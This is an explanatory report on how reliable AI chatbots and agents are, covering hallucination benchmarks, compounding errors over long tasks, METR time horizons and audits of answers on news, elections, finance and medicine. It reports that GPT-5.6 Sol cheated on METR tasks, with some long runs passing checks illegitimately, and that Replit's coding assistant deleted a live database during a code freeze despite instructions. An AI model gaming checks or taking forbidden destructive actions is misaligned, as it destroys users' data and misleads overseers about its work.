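Fable 5.1 is the better choice for someone who can easily check the answers. Carbon scores higher once the penalty for an error exceeds about half a point. The last column is only a rough guide, since either model might answer fewer questions if the prompt stated the higher penalty.

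The published hallucination rate is easy to misread because it is the share of wrong answers among only the questions that a model did not answer correctly. Fable 5.1 gives wrong answers to 22% of all questions, but its hallucination rate is about 69% (22 out of 32). The lowest rate on the current version is 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon. But Argon isn't among the top three on the overall score, so it can't have answered more than about half the questions correctly.

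A model can have a low rate without having much knowledge. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that must have declined nearly every question it couldn't answer. The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin* reports that Grok 4.20 set a record of 22% in March 2026 while trailing the best models in general ability.

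Models have improved quickly over the past year. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test that November, even the best models scored only slightly above zero. Earlier in 2026, Artificial Analysis put GPT-5.5 at 57% accuracy but a score of only 20, because it answered 37% of all the questions wrongly. GPT-6 Astra later scored 44. The current version of the test leaves out questions that had become too easy, so its scores aren't directly comparable with these. Leaked questions don't seem to explain the gains, because the scores of 86 models on the private and public questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points.

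### What web search changes

A model that can search the web doesn't have to rely on its training data. HalluHard, a benchmark by researchers in Switzerland and Germany, measures how much this helps. It has 950 opening questions about law, medicine, research and programming, each with two follow-ups. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, search cut Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate from about 60% to 30% and GPT-5.2 Thinking's from 53.8% to 38.2%.

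On the research questions, the benchmark also checked whether each cited source existed and whether it supported the claim. Search reduced Opus 4.5's rate of bad references from 38.6% to 7%. The share of its claims that lacked support in the source fell from 83.9% but was still 29.5%. A reader who finds that a cited paper exists may wrongly conclude that the claim is sound.

More reasoning helped less than one might expect, because the models then wrote longer answers with more claims that could be wrong. These models are about a year old, and the questions ask for much more detail than a short factual quiz, so the rates don't show how often current chatbots are wrong in everyday use. (A later section covers audits of public chatbots.)

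Search also doesn't remove a model's incentive to guess. When a search finds nothing useful, the model can still invent an answer, and right-or-wrong marking still rewards guessing.

### Unanswerable questions and false premises

Some questions are impossible for a model to answer. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* combines four kinds in one benchmark: questions about invented things, events after the model's training data ends, very obscure facts, and material that the user hasn't supplied. "I don't know" is a good reply to a question about an obscure fact, but the model should ask for a missing document and point out a false assumption. A test that records only whether an answer was right, wrong or declined doesn't capture these differences.

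In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots, without giving any context, what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT's answer was "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude's described an investment fund, and DeepSeek's was "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and none included a question about where the user had seen the letters.

A question with a false premise can lead a model to invent more elaborate falsehoods. Soon after ChatGPT's release in 2022, the data scientist Teresa Kubacka asked it about a "cycloidal inverted electromagnon", a phenomenon she had made up. Its explanation and citations were so plausible that she checked whether the phenomenon actually existed. The example shows why a user can't judge whether an answer is correct by how detailed it is, though later models may well do better on such an obvious invention.

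Anthropic's 2025 research on Claude suggests one way a model can fail to recognize that it doesn't know an answer. The researchers found circuits that make Claude decline to answer by default and that switch off when it has enough information. Sometimes a familiar name switches them off even though Claude knows little about the person, and Claude then makes something up. If other models work similarly, a half-familiar name may be riskier than an unknown one.

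## Do errors build up when a model acts alone, and are newer models more reliable?

A user can read a chatbot's wrong answer before acting on it, but an agent goes straight to its next step, so it may build on a mistake for an hour before anyone checks.

The simplest model of how errors build up assumes that an agent gets each step right with the same probability p, that the steps are independent, and that nothing corrects a mistake. The chance of getting all n steps right is then pⁿ. For a task of 100 steps, that is 37% when p = 0.99 and 90% when p = 0.999. This improvement of 0.9 percentage points per step would barely show in a test of single steps, but over 100 steps it turns an agent that usually fails into one that usually succeeds.

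Setting pⁿ equal to a target success rate s and solving for n gives the longest task the agent can complete at that rate:

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

A model that makes a tenth as many errors per step can complete tasks ten times as long. Yann LeCun used similar assumptions in a 2023 talk, on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. Once accuracy per step is high, small further gains make much longer tasks possible, so progress can seem to be slowing on benchmarks of short tasks when it isn't. But the last column of the table shows that an agent that completes a 693-step task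 half the time reaches 99% success only on tasks of about ten steps.

### Recovery, linked errors and harder steps

Real agents can sometimes correct their mistakes. If an agent gets 99% of steps right but also notices and fixes nine out of ten of its mistakes, only one step in 1,000 leaves an uncorrected error, and its success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Learning to recover can therefore help as much as making fewer mistakes. According to the second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), leading systems still struggled in February 2026 to recover from basic errors in longer workflows.

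Errors can also be linked. Suppose an agent misreads the instructions in 1% of its 100-step tasks and gets every step of those tasks wrong, but makes no other mistakes. It still gets 99% of steps right, yet it completes 99% of the tasks.

Mistakes are linked in a more worrying way when one makes the next more likely. This matters when an agent could still recover, since several mistakes are harder to undo than one, and when each further mistake does more harm. It doesn't change the chance of a flawless run, because the first mistake has already ruled that out.

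Later steps may be harder too, partly because the context keeps growing. Suppose the error rate rises evenly from 0.1% at the first step to 1.9% at the hundredth. The average is 1%, so the success rate over all 100 steps is again about 37%. But someone who tested only the first ten steps and put their average error rate into the formula would predict about 83%.

### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues tested whether models fail at long tasks even when they have nothing to plan. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. They used Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and told them to answer without writing out any reasoning.

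All but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. By the simple formula, that is an average accuracy of about 95% per turn. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones, although the task required no extra knowledge.

Accuracy per turn also fell as the task went on. A turn counted as correct if the model added the new number properly, even to a wrong total. To find the cause, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and varied the share that were wrong. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone caused some of the drop. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers increased.

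Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and suggest that it comes from training models to continue text in a likely way, since a record full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them. Making models larger didn't prevent it. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, but they did worse when it contained wrong answers.

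Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were unaffected by earlier errors, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their training may have taught them to aim for a correct result instead of a likely continuation. It may also have helped that the software removed their old reasoning from the context and that their new reasoning didn't refer to earlier answers. The experiment doesn't show which of these explanations are correct.

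Telling models to recheck their totals was less effective. It helped Gemma models at first, but the checks filled up the context and accuracy then fell sharply. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, and sometimes made mistakes while checking. Keeping only the most recent turns worked better, but a running total suits this method unusually well because the model needs only the latest figure.

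In another test, models received many words at once and had to give the total in a single reply. The table shows the longest list on which each model was right at least 80% of the time, and the accuracy per step this would require under the simple formula.

| Model | Steps at 80% success | Implied accuracy per step (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 99.95 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94 |
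| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81 |

A single-step test would barely distinguish these four models, but GPT-5 could handle lists 18 times as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without written reasoning, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 couldn't complete more than six steps.

Adding numbers is far simpler than most work people give to agents. The researchers also judged that between 20% and 48% of failed runs from three more realistic benchmarks resembled self-conditioning. For example, a shopping agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. These judgments are subjective, and an agent can get stuck in a loop for other reasons.

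Length is still a problem for newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 in the logic exercise by Koplow and colleagues when the models couldn't run code. But the formula can also underestimate how often models succeed at longer tasks. If an agent completes half its tasks, the formula predicts that it will complete 25% of tasks twice as long. In Mittal's tests, each doubling of task length cut the odds of success by about 36%, which would make the figure 39%.

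### Fifteen models over two years

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to see whether newer agents are more reliable overall. The oldest model, Claude 3 Haiku, came out in March 2024, and the newest, Gemini 3.5 Flash, in May 2026.

The Princeton team used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and combine what it finds. In the airline tasks from τ-bench, an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used the remaining 26.

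Each agent attempted every task five times under normal conditions. The researchers then changed the conditions in three ways:

- Paraphrases: GPT-4o rewrote each request in five ways that imitate hurried users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments.
- Technical faults: software interfered with 20% of tool calls, mostly with timeouts, server errors and messages that the agent had made too many requests.
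- Altered formats: times changed from 14:00 to 2:00 PM, for example, and the names of data fields changed from "flight_number" to "flightNumber".

After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then checked the record for broken rules, such as a skipped identity check or a refund of the wrong amount.

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but the overall reliability score, an average of consistency, robustness and predictability, rose only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA. The researchers suggest that an airline database allows only a limited range of actions, while the open web gives an agent many more ways to go wrong.

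Agents did worst on consistency, often failing to repeat a task they had already solved. They tended to use the same kinds of actions each time but in a different order, and on GAIA the amount of computation varied widely between runs. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can find more ways to approach a task.

Technical faults and altered formats had little effect on most models. Paraphrases had more, especially on GAIA, where several models became much less accurate. On the airline tasks, most of the strongest models lost little accuracy. A model that misreads a GAIA question may start the wrong web search and follow it for many steps. This is less likely on the airline tasks because they allow only a limited set of actions.

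Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, particularly Claude. But on GAIA, the agents got no better at telling which of their own answers were wrong, and some of the newest models were worse than older ones. On the airline tasks, this ability generally improved, but most models' confidence ratings were still almost no help in identifying which tasks had gone wrong.

Newer models also broke fewer rules on the airline tasks. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation, and most violations were low or moderate in severity.

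### What the Princeton scores leave out

The researchers acknowledge that two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do. They also ran each benchmark with only one scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and returns their output. A different scaffold might change the results by retrying failed steps or keeping better notes. The airline test has only 26 tasks, so each one is worth almost 4 points of accuracy.

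The choice of measures was partly subjective, and it may make progress look slower than it was. An agent that fails every time also scores well on outcome consistency. Suppose an old agent has a 10% chance of success on every task and a new one has an 80% chance. The old agent scores 0.64 for consistency and the new one only 0.36. Most users would still call the new agent more reliable, because it succeeds five times in a row on 33% of tasks, while the old one almost never does.

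An agent also gets a higher overall score for taking the same actions in the same order and using similar amounts of computation each time. An auditor may care about this, but a customer who gets the right refund probably won't. When flexibility is useful, the researchers suggest leaving out the measures of the steps the agent takes.

The temperature settings may also have favoured older models. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, which removes most random variation. Many of the newer models in the study are reasoning models, which don't allow this and ran at their default settings. Some of their inconsistency may therefore come from sampling that the older models didn't use.

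The high scores for tolerating technical faults, on the other hand, may overstate how well the agents did. In the code outlined in the paper, the software retries a failed call up to three times before it reports an error to the agent, with a 30% chance of success on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. If the experiment worked this way, agents saw a fault in only about 2% of their calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), not 20%. The scores would then be weak evidence of how agents handle a service that keeps failing.

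These problems mostly affect the finding that consistency and robustness have changed little. They don't explain why agents on GAIA got no better at recognising their own mistakes, which is probably the study's most important evidence that reliability doesn't always rise with accuracy.

### Longer tasks at 50% and 80% success

METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI agents work on their own, is much more optimistic. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) argues that agents struggle more with putting many actions together than with the individual steps, so METR measures the length of task an agent can complete.

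METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it, not the time the agent takes. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how agents attempt software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, usually six times each. METR then fits a curve to show how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which the chance of success on the curve is 50% and 80%.

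Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists both figures for models released up to April 2026. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
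| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

For comparison, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reports METR's time horizons for GPT-5 in August 2025 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. The best 80% horizon grew roughly sevenfold in about eight months. METR changed its set of tasks during that time, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but the change alone can't explain growth this large.

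If agents followed the simple formula, the 50% horizon would always be about three times the 80% horizon, because ln(0.5)/ln(0.8) = 3.1. In the table, it is four to ten times as long. One likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An agent can therefore find a long task easy and still be unable to do a shorter one.

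Estimates of the longest time horizons are the least certain. Only five of METR's 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, and METR warned that its measurements above that length were unreliable. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's David Rein describing the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as "extremely noisy".

Cheating makes the figures even harder to interpret. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks. Its 50% horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted these runs as failures, 71 hours if it left them out and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR doesn't consider any of these a reliable estimate. According to Metavert, METR also reviewed runs that had passed the automatic checks on tasks longer than eight hours, and judged at least 16% of them illegitimate. An agent that passes a check without doing the work is especially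 risky when nobody reviews the result.

METR published new results on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) states in its full title that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and found continued exponential growth on some kinds of work. Models did worse when the task required judgment. For example, when they were asked to design new tests of AI, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful.

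### Benchmark tasks and real work

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* cites METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real work. In METR's tasks, software can score every answer automatically, agents don't have to deal with other agents, and very few tasks penalize a single mistake. An agent can often run its program, see an error message and try again, which it can't do after sending a payment to the wrong account.

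Figures from inside AI companies show lower success rates but clear improvement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete its researchers' tasks on their own. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

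These figures also depart from the simple formula. If the longer tasks take about twice as long, the formula predicts a drop from 46% to 21%, but the agents managed 35%. Because success changes so slowly with task length, agents reach high success rates only on very short tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates from company data that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for unclear requests and faulty tools.

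Some of the gap between Naam's minutes and METR's hours comes from how they measure time. METR times skilled people who are new to the project, and an expert who knows it well might be up to ten times faster. Dividing the early Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours by ten gives 19 minutes, close to the OpenAI figure. But OpenAI's data run to October, when its researchers presumably had stronger models, so the difference in how time is measured probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

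Tests at Epoch AI, a research group, support the same conclusion. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the group's own work. All six, including the two that lead Epoch's index of general capability, fell short of the standard the group expects of an employee.

### Would a capable enough model be reliable anyway?

METR's results give some support to the view that reliability needs no separate attention. GPT-5 had an 80% chance of completing a 25-minute task. The early Mythos Preview had the same chance on a task of about three hours, so it should complete most 25-minute tasks more reliably than GPT-5 did. The fall in rule violations and the longer lists in the experiment by Sinha and colleagues also suggest that stronger models are more dependable on a given task.

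But people also give stronger models harder work. A user who moves from two-hour tasks to 17-hour tasks as the models improve will still see about half of the tasks fail. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 5.5 times its 80% horizon, and Mythos Preview's was 5.6 times. Some participants in the LessWrong discussion *metr time horizons now 10x year* thought the two horizons had begun to diverge. Claude Opus 4.6's ratio of ten fits that idea, but the range around that estimate is so wide that it is weak evidence, and METR describes the two trends as very similar.

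Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether to judge models on the same tasks over time or on the hardest tasks people now give them. Reliability has clearly improved on the same tasks, but on harder ones, greater capability has mostly raised the difficulty at which agents become unreliable.

Rabanser and colleagues expect models to stay far from perfect accuracy for the foreseeable future, because benchmarks keep getting harder as models improve. Their argument for measuring reliability separately from accuracy is strongest when an agent works without supervision. An assistant that gets 90% of tasks right can be useful to a programmer who checks its suggestions. If an agent with the same accuracy issues refunds unchecked, one customer in ten may get the wrong result.

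Neither of METR's success rates is high enough for that kind of work. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. METR expects a similar trend at higher success rates, but that is an extrapolation. The 80% figures don't show when an agent will be able to do an hour's work correctly 99 times out of 100.

"Capability" also covers several things that don't improve together. In the running-total experiment, making models larger didn't stop old mistakes from causing new ones, but having them reason did. Calibration has improved more than the ability to pick out wrong answers. GPT-5.6 Sol was capable enough to find ways to cheat on METR's tasks. So the claim that capability brings reliability is partly true, but it is a poor reason to stop measuring reliability or working on it directly.

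### The Replit database

In 2025, an AI coding assistant from the software company Replit deleted a database that a live service was using, despite instructions not to. Rabanser and colleagues cite articles from Business Insider and Tom's Hardware, both with headlines reporting that Replit's chief executive apologised. According to the Tom's Hardware headline, the assistant deleted the database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software, and called this a catastrophic error in judgment.

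The assistant's explanation is weak evidence about the cause. A model writes an apology the same way it writes any other text, so it can give a plausible reason whether or not that reason is correct. The incident also doesn't show how often such agents delete things, since news outlets don't report the many sessions in which nothing went wrong.

A single command can cause this kind of failure, without a long chain of small errors. An agent that recovers from 99% of its mistakes is still dangerous if the remaining 1% includes deleting data that nobody can restore. METR's tasks rarely penalize a single mistake, so results on them would provide little evidence about this risk.

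The Princeton researchers argue that their tests could have found the weakness before release. An evaluator could have looked for severe, irreversible actions, and could have reworded the request to see whether the agent still obeyed the ban on deleting the database. This is plausible, but the researchers didn't test Replit's agent, and it is easier to choose the right test after an accident.

Rare errors are also hard to find by testing. Suppose an agent deletes an important database in one run out of 10,000. Running each of the 26 airline tasks five times gives 130 runs, with about a 1.3% chance that the error appears. An evaluator would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A company with thousands of customers could reach that number within days. For an error this serious, denying the agent permission to delete the database is safer than relying on a clean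 test result.

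## What happens when people rely on the answers?

Removing an agent's permission to delete a database keeps it from deleting one by mistake, but no similar restriction protects someone who asks a chatbot for a voting deadline and gets the wrong date. The wrong date does harm only if the person believes it and acts on it, so the outcome depends on the person as well as the model.

In audits, researchers put questions to chatbots and score the answers. This shows how often the answers are wrong, but not what people do with them. Experiments show how people use a model, usually on made-up tasks, and can compare people who have a model with people who don't. Recorded cases, such as court rulings on invented citations, show that people do act on wrong answers, but not how often they do so.

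### News

In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, which led the project, chose the questions from real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?". Journalists then rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had produced each one.

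According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem, though not necessarily a false claim. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, and included missing links and citations to pages that didn't support the claim. Significant accuracy problems, including altered quotations, affected 20%. Gemini had a significant problem in 76% of its answers, compared with 30 to 37% for the others, but nearly all of that difference came from sourcing. The rate of significant accuracy problems ranged only from 18 to 22% across the four assistants.

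Many of the wrong answers were out of date. In late May, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope in response to at least one broadcaster, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date of Francis's death.

The broadcasters have an interest in the result, because chatbots may draw readers away from their sites. Their prompts also asked the assistants to use a particular broadcaster's sources where possible. Most people wouldn't do that, and it may have caused some of the sourcing errors. But the broadcasters also lifted the technical blocks that normally stop AI companies from accessing their content, which should have helped the assistants.

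The BBC had run a similar test six months earlier. In the BBC's set of answers, the share with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%. That drop is too large to be chance, although the questions had changed. The share with accuracy problems fell only from 31% to 25%, which could be chance with 237 answers in the second round. All of these assistants now use newer models, so the audit is better evidence of the kinds of mistakes chatbots make than of how often they make them now.

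### Public services

In *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) tested what models know about British government services. Working with the Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, they had a model write 22,066 questions and reference answers from pages on gov.uk, the government's website. They scored most of the 11 models on 7,355 of these questions, but used only 500 for the four OpenAI models they reached through the company's interface. The models could not search the web.

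A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, split each answer into separate claims and checked them against the reference answer. Two fractions then make up the score:

- precision = supported claims / all claims in the answer
- recall = supported claims / facts in the reference, up to a maximum of 1

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference has eight facts and a model makes ten claims, six of them supported. Precision is 0.6, recall is 0.75 and the score is 0.67. A true claim missing from the reference lowers the score just as much as a false one, so an average score of 0.8 doesn't mean that 20% of the answers were wrong.

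The averages ranged from 0.75 to 0.87. Claude Haiku 4.5 came first, even though its answers contained an average of about 17 more claims than the reference. If a typical reference had ten facts, a score of 0.87 would require the judge to accept about 21 of 27 claims as supported by those ten. Several claims can rest on the same fact, but accepting so many suggests the judge was lenient. It is also the model whose accuracy collapsed in Brittlebench when quotation marks surrounded the prompt. However, the researchers found that the judge agreed closely with humans in a small sample.

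The spread of the scores is more informative than their average. GPT-5.2's median score was 0.96 but its mean was only 0.81, so most of its answers closely matched the reference while a minority were very poor. In one poor answer reported by the Open Data Institute, Llama 3.1 8B said that a parent needs a court order to add an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate, which could send someone to court unnecessarily. When the prompt included no example answers, no model declined to answer more than 1.4% of the questions.

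### Election rules in English and Spanish

US election rules vary by state and often change between elections, so they test whether a chatbot's information is current. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a study for the research organisation Institute for Strategic Dialogue, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six models 20 questions about each of ten states in June 2026. They asked every question once in English and once in Spanish, with web search on, and collected 2,400 answers.

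Fifteen of the 20 questions were ordinary, such as whether the user can vote by mail. A model flagged possible mistakes, and analysts then compared the answers with official sources. The table shows the percentage of answers to these questions that were accurate and complete. The Spanish figures for Gemini, Grok and Claude are estimates based on the published drops and the overall average.

| Model | English (%) | Spanish (%) |
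|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89 | 82 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84 | about 63 |
| Grok 4.3 | 66 | about 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64 | about 50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63 | 40 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61 | 38 |
| All six | 71 | 55 |

Each model's figure is based on 150 answers, so GPT-5.5's lead over Gemini in English could be due to chance. The gap between English and Spanish is much too large to be due to chance, and every model did worse in Spanish.

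In English, 16% of the answers left out something a voter might need, and 12% were outdated or wrong. Muse Spark twice gave the election date as 4 November instead of 3 November. In Spanish, 18% were outdated or wrong, but most of the gap between the two languages came from answers that got the basics right and left out a relevant deadline or exception.

Models may also search less often in Spanish. When questions contained false or misleading claims, one in six Spanish answers had no links, compared with about 3% of English ones. For ordinary questions, answers without sources were complete only a third of the time across both languages, and less than a tenth of the time in Spanish.

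Voters could miss a vital detail if they didn't already know to ask about it. Utah asks voters to write a four-digit identification number on a postal ballot, but officials can check the signature instead if the number is missing. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Only 4 of 36 answers to three broader questions about voting by post mentioned it.

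The models handled false claims much better. They rejected 91% of those in English and 89% in Spanish, and agreed with only 11 of 600. Journalists have debunked many of these claims in detail, which gives models plenty of material to draw on. Fewer people write about a change to Arizona's deadline for correcting a signature, and five of the six models got that deadline wrong.

These figures probably overstate the problem for the country as a whole, because the researchers chose states with recent rule changes and disputes. They also accessed five of the models through developer interfaces, so voters using the apps may see different answers. CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts* reports that chatbots now avoid some of the obvious errors earlier models made, though state and local sources still give voters more complete information.

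### Financial questions

Saturn's *Artificial Authority* (2026) tested 18 models on 121 questions about subjects such as pensions, tax and debt. Randall's *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (2026) reports that the company asked each question five times and that 17 current models passed 43% of the time on average. On hard questions, which combined several tax rules and exact figures, they passed 12% of the time. The best model, Claude Opus 5 with reasoning, passed 61% of the time overall and 33% of the time on hard questions.

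An answer passed only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. If an answer needs ten of these elements, even a model that gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others, will pass only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰).

More than half of the failures were incomplete answers, including 18% that left out a required figure, limit or deadline. Invented rules made up 6.1% of the failures and outdated ones 2.3%, or about 3.5% and 1.3% of all answers. Those rates are far below the overall failure rate of 57%, but some of the mistakes would be expensive. Tom's Guide's *AI could be costing you money* describes a model that told a graduate that moving abroad would stop their student loan payments, when the move could raise them.

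Free models failed 63% of the time and paid ones 49%, which matters because people who can't afford an adviser are probably more likely to use the free ones. Saturn sells AI software to financial advice firms, so it benefits if people distrust general chatbots. The scoring rule explains much of Saturn's headline figure, and a reader who sees only that figure could easily conclude that chatbots invent most of their financial advice.

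A health audit in the journal *BMJ Open* tested older models with questions designed to mislead them, so its error rate doesn't apply to ordinary questions put to current chatbots.

Both the election and the financial audits found that omissions were more common than false statements. Users may find omissions harder to notice, because an omission leaves no statement to check. A web search can expose an invented rule, but users will look for a missing exception only if they suspect there is one.

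### The Oxford trial of medical advice

An audit also assumes that the person asks the question well and understands the answer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption at Oxford with 1,298 people in the UK.

Participants read medical scenarios from a set of ten written by doctors. They had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, on a five-step scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any source, such as a search engine. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the three models.

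On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using them did so in at most 34.5%, compared with about 47% for the control group. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time, while people using them did so at most 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group. Little of the models' ability to identify conditions therefore carried over to the participants' final answers.

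The researchers read 30 of the conversations, and Nature Asia (2026) reports that participants often gave the model incomplete or incorrect information. Laban and colleagues found a similar problem when a request arrives in pieces, but here sometimes the missing pieces never arrived. Models also gave misleading information. In one case, two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

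GPT-4o named at least one relevant condition in about 66% of its conversations, but participants did so in their final answers less often, by roughly 30 percentage points. The models usually suggested more than one condition, and participants had trouble picking the right one. A model that is better at medicine might not fix this, because the participants had already received a relevant suggestion and didn't use it.

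Tests with simulated users can miss this problem. When Bean and colleagues had another model play the participant, it named a relevant condition about 61% of the time, far more often than real people did. The splitting experiments described earlier also used a simulated user, so real conversations could go worse than the simulated ones.

The trial is strong evidence that a model's exam score can't predict how well people will do with its help. It doesn't show that current chatbots make people worse at judging their own symptoms. The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. The participants were also acting out someone else's illness. A person with a real headache knows how bad it is and can answer follow-up questions, but may also be frightened and describe it poorly.

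### Accepting wrong suggestions

The Oxford participants often failed to use good advice. People can also accept bad advice. The tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough is called automation bias.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested this with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All of them had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases.

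Doctors given the unaltered suggestions scored 84.9% on average, and those given the faulty ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% interval 7.3 to 20.7). If the errors did no harm on the other three cases, they lowered scores on the affected ones by about 28 points. Training and expertise evidently didn't prevent the problem. But the experiment had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether faulty suggestions are worse than none.

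In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave participants short reasoning puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. Some participants worked alone, while others could consult an AI assistant that the researchers had secretly set to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. People with the assistant were 25 points more accurate than those working alone when it was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Using the assistant also made people more confident, even when it had misled them. Paying participants for correct answers and giving them feedback after each answer reduced the harm but didn't remove it.

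On those figures, let a be the share of questions that the assistant answers correctly. The average change in accuracy is 25a − 15(1 − a), which is above zero when a is greater than 37.5%. People could therefore do better on average even with an assistant that is wrong more than half of the time. This result depends on the puzzles being hard for most people. On easier questions, correct answers would help less and wrong answers would do more harm. The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally bad, but one wrong drug dose can outweigh many small improvements.

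Checking takes effort, which helps explain why people skip it. For an experiment in *Bias in the Loop*, Beck and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to review an AI system's suggestions. Participants who had to correct the errors they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag them. People who were sceptical of AI caught more mistakes than those who liked it. Paying participants for performance had no consistent effect.

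Journalists in the EBU audit reported that properly checking a single news answer could take hours, partly because the links often led nowhere useful. Few readers would do that, and many see no reason to. In a BBC survey, just over a third of British adults said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately. Advice to "always check the answer" is sensible, but following it uses up much of the time the chatbot was supposed to save.

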